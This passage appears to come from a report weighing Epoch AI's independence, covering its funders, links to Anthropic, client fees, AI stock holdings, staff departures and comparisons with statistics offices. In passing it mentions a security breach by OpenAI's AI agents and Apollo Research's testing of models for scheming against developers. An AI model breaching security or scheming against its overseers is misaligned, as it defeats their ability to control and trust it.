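This includes small donations and the Schmidt Sciences grant as well as fees, so clients probably supplied no more than a fifth of the money. Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 percent, a better measure of Epoch AI's dependence in those years than the 96 percent, which ignores fees. The split between the years looks odd, with $3.1 million of other income in 2024 and only $0.3 million in 2025, when Epoch AI had 13 commissioned projects and consultations. Some clients may have paid in advance, or Epoch AI may assign grants to different years in its accounts than on its funding page.

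### A funder that uses the estimates it pays for

Coefficient Giving files its grants to Epoch AI under "potential risks from advanced AI". Luke Muehlhauser, who runs its grantmaking on AI governance and policy, told Epoch AI that Coefficient Giving's strategy depends heavily on how soon powerful AI will arrive, and that it often uses numbers from Epoch AI's reports in its analysis. If those numbers show fast progress, Coefficient Giving has more reason to spend money on AI risks, including on Epoch AI, so the institute would gain financially from exaggerating how fast AI is advancing.

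But Coefficient Giving has good reason to want accurate numbers, since acting on wrong ones would waste its money. Epoch AI has also published findings that point toward slower progress, such as its forecast of a shortage of training text and its estimate that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

Shared assumptions seem a more likely problem than deliberate pressure. At its launch, Epoch AI described a close collaboration with Open Philanthropy and named Tom Davidson, who worked there, as an adviser. By January 2026, Davidson and Ajeya Cotra, another former Open Philanthropy researcher, held two of the four seats on Epoch AI's board. Maria de la Lama and Jaime Sevilla, who runs the institute, held the other two. Davidson and Cotra both wrote well-known forecasts at Open Philanthropy in which computing power was a main driver of AI progress. A board with this background is unlikely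 to ask whether Epoch AI puts too much effort into measuring computing power. It also seems poorly placed to act as an outside check on the institute's management or its largest funder.

Losing Coefficient Giving's support would hurt Epoch AI, which raised about $2.5 million a year from other funders in 2024 and 2025, half of what it spent in 2025. Good Ventures has abruptly stopped funding some causes before, though they made up less than 5 percent of its giving, and Open Philanthropy apologized to the grantees affected. The October 2026 grant makes such a loss less dangerous for a few years, if Epoch AI receives the money early and can save part of it.

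### Links to Anthropic through the funder

Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's revenue, computing power and model performance, and Epoch's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has several ties to the company. Moskovitz and Tuna, who co-founded Coefficient Giving according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, were early investors in Anthropic. A New York Times article quoted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* reports that they moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Holden Karnofsky, another co-founder of Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic and is married to its president,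 Daniela Amodei.

These ties may become more important now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient Giving as a favorite of Anthropic's executives and likely to be one of the two main channels for the new wealth. Coefficient Giving was already relying less on its founders' money. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that donors other than Good Ventures gave over $200 million in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before.

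Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Her example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate a security breach by OpenAI's AI agents. Redwood has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which also funds Epoch AI, so the argument applies to Epoch AI too. But the October grant came a month before Anthropic's listing, so proceeds from the listing can't have paid for it.

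These ties could bias Epoch AI's work for or against Anthropic. Donors who own Anthropic shares would benefit from flattering estimates, while Moskovitz has publicly said that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. Nothing suggests that either interest has affected Epoch AI's numbers, but an official comparing AI developers should still know about the ties, which Epoch AI's funding page doesn't mention.

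### Fees from the companies it measures

In 2025, xAI paid Epoch AI to examine how well Grok 4 does mathematics, and Google DeepMind paid for a similar study of Gemini Deep Think. Google DeepMind also commissioned the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which compares Google's models with those of its competitors. The formula is the same for all developers. The choice of benchmarks could favor one of them, but Epoch AI launched and runs the Index on its own.

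Epoch AI's main answer is that it wants full editorial independence over anything it publishes, whoever paid for the work. Whether it will have that independence is one of six questions it asks before accepting a client. When Epoch AI described its criteria in June 2025, it listed five questions, none of them about editorial independence. The addition is welcome, but a criterion for choosing clients offers less protection than a contract term that outsiders can read.

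The FrontierMath results are stronger evidence that Epoch AI's work is independent. Epoch AI gave o3 a much lower score than its client OpenAI had announced, and an Anthropic model came first after the audit that OpenAI paid for.

A client can also influence what readers learn by choosing which studies to commission. If a company commissioned detailed studies only of models it expected to do well, readers would get too favorable an impression of the company even if every study were accurate. Epoch AI reduces this problem by regularly testing publicly available models that it chooses itself.

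Confidentiality is another risk. In June 2025, Epoch AI was considering testing models for AI companies before release. It would have learned more about testing, but it worried that nondisclosure agreements would prevent it from sharing its findings. It also accepts that it can't reveal company secrets or the details of upcoming regulation. Its promise to disclose research sponsorship and data access covers agreements with industry and doesn't clearly extend to work for governments.

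Some of Epoch AI's clients are investors, who can trade on what they learn. Epoch AI offers clients private reports on how its research applies to them. A fund that saw an estimate of chip sales before publication could profit from it. Epoch AI's funding page has no rule on whether clients may see unpublished figures.

### Investments in AI stocks

Epoch AI holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that if AI becomes very important, these stocks will probably rise, giving it more money when its work matters most. The drawback is that it owns shares in an industry whose sales, spending and growth it estimates.

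The temptation for Epoch AI to slant its work to benefit its investments is probably weak. If it had $2 million in AI stocks and one of its charts raised their price by 1 percent, it would gain $20,000, far less than its reputation for accuracy is worth. The conflict would be more serious if the holdings were much larger or concentrated in a company such as Nvidia. Outsiders can't tell whether they are, because Epoch AI doesn't disclose the size of its investments, the companies it invests in or any limits on trading around its publications.

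The stocks give Epoch AI a second reason to portray AI as growing rapidly. Overstating that growth could please a funder worried about AI and raise the value of Epoch AI's shares in AI companies.

Coefficient Giving, which sometimes invests in companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity, has taken a stricter approach to a related problem. Its standard practice will be to give any resulting shares directly to the Against Malaria Foundation to keep its AI policy work "credibly independent", according to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Epoch AI could remove most of its own conflict of interest by holding only funds that track the whole market.

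### Staff who left to automate work

In April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, the co-founder who had apologized for the secrecy around FrontierMath, announced a startup called Mechanize. Three other Epoch AI employees left with him. The startup builds simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data to help AI systems learn to do people's jobs. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported on the angry reaction to Mechanize's stated goal, the "full automation of all work".

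Some of the anger came from people who work on AI risk. They argued that Epoch AI had taken money meant to make AI safer, and that its staff were now using what they had learned to speed up AI. One critic called this a betrayal but admitted that they did not know which results Mechanize was using. An Epoch AI employee replied that the field would become an intellectual bubble if it relied only on forecasts by committed safety advocates.

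For a government that wants neutral data, the employee's argument is stronger. One of Mechanize's founders had said on Epoch AI's own YouTube channel that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly everything people can, was 30 to 40 years away. That forecast is unwelcome to a funder worried about powerful AI arriving soon, but Epoch AI published it. Staff have also left to work on AI safety. Marius Hobbhahn, another co-founder of Epoch AI, started Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior such as scheming against their developers.

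The departures do raise a narrower question about how Epoch AI chose its projects. An employee who plans to start a company has a reason to steer an institute toward research that the company could use. By June 2025, Epoch AI had run pilots for benchmarks on software engineering and remote work, which are close to Mechanize's business. There is no public evidence that an employee steered Epoch AI in this way. Epoch AI says it may negotiate a fair price when former staff want to make money from work they did there, but it hasn't said whether it made such a deal with Mechanize.

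### How funding affects which questions get studied

Epoch AI's open data and stated intervals help readers catch biased results, but they don't help with a study that Epoch AI never carried out.

Epoch AI's impact report for 2025 gives direct evidence that money affects which studies get done. It describes three investigations, each about three months long, that Epoch AI was ready to start if someone paid for them: how fast the cost of running models will fall, whether training data will run short, and how widely people use AI. It also says that extending Epoch AI's satellite tracking to China and other countries would take a larger donation.

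Two of these gaps affect figures that officials already use. The forecast of when human-written text will run out dates from June 2024, and the largest gap in the data center tracker is China. By contrast, Epoch AI had clients for its work on the power demand of AI training (EPRI), generations of chips (ARIA) and mathematics (OpenAI), and completed all three. This pattern could arise without anyone discouraging the missing studies, because a small institute starts with the work it has funding for.

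General support should weaken the effect, because Epoch AI can spend it on whatever it considers important. More than 90 percent of the money from Coefficient Giving has come in this form. Epoch AI also says it uses the profits from paid work mainly to subsidize its public research. If the October 2026 grant works as intended, some of the neglected studies should appear in the next year or two. If they don't, it would be harder to blame a lack of money.

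### Who vouches for Epoch AI

The testimonials in Epoch AI's impact report come from ten readers who answered its own survey. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, for example, says Epoch AI is among the organizations he cites most. Rohin Shah says Google DeepMind uses the method behind the Capabilities Index to understand its unreleased models.

Respect from groups that disagree about AI is a good sign, but these ten readers aren't ten independent references, even if they are all sincere. At least half have a financial link to Epoch AI or its main funder. Muehlhauser works for Coefficient Giving. Shah's employer is a client of Epoch AI, and so is the AI Index, which Rishi Bommasani's institute at Stanford publishes. Two others work for Redwood Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which share Epoch AI's funder. The Centre received almost $3 million from Open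 Philanthropy in early 2025. Transformer, which has reported on Epoch AI's research, also discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder.

Uses that Epoch AI didn't solicit are more persuasive. The Federal Reserve, the White House and the International Energy Agency had no obvious financial reason to choose its data. But they may have chosen it because little else was available, so their use of it doesn't show that the data is accurate. The published criticism is mostly about secrecy and loyalty, and the critics have not shown that a funder or client altered any of Epoch AI's numbers.

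### How official statistics protect their independence

A statistical body can be trustworthy even if it depends on a single funder. A national statistics office also gets most of its money from one source, the government, which has a strong interest in what the figures show about jobs and prices. Many countries therefore have rules that limit how the government can use its power.

In the UK, a 2007 law set up the UK Statistics Authority, which answers to Parliament rather than to ministers. Statistics offices there announce release dates in advance, so nobody can hold back bad news until after an election, and a separate regulatory arm checks their work against a published code. Many offices also limit who can see sensitive figures before release, and can legally require companies to answer their questions.

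Epoch AI has no outside regulator, no legal power to demand data and no fixed calendar for most of its estimates. It can change its priorities within weeks, which is useful in a fast-moving field but also makes it easier for a funder's interests to shape its program. A statistics office, by contrast, has to keep publishing the unemployment rate even when there is little interest in it.

Epoch AI is more open with its data than statistics offices are. Statistics offices usually have to keep companies' individual answers secret, so outsiders can't recalculate the national totals from the original data. Epoch AI works mostly from public evidence and can publish its figures for each model, chip and data center, often with the reasoning behind them.

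Legal protection can also fail. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures. No government can dismiss Epoch AI's director, but Coefficient Giving can decline to renew its grants, and no law requires it to give a reason.
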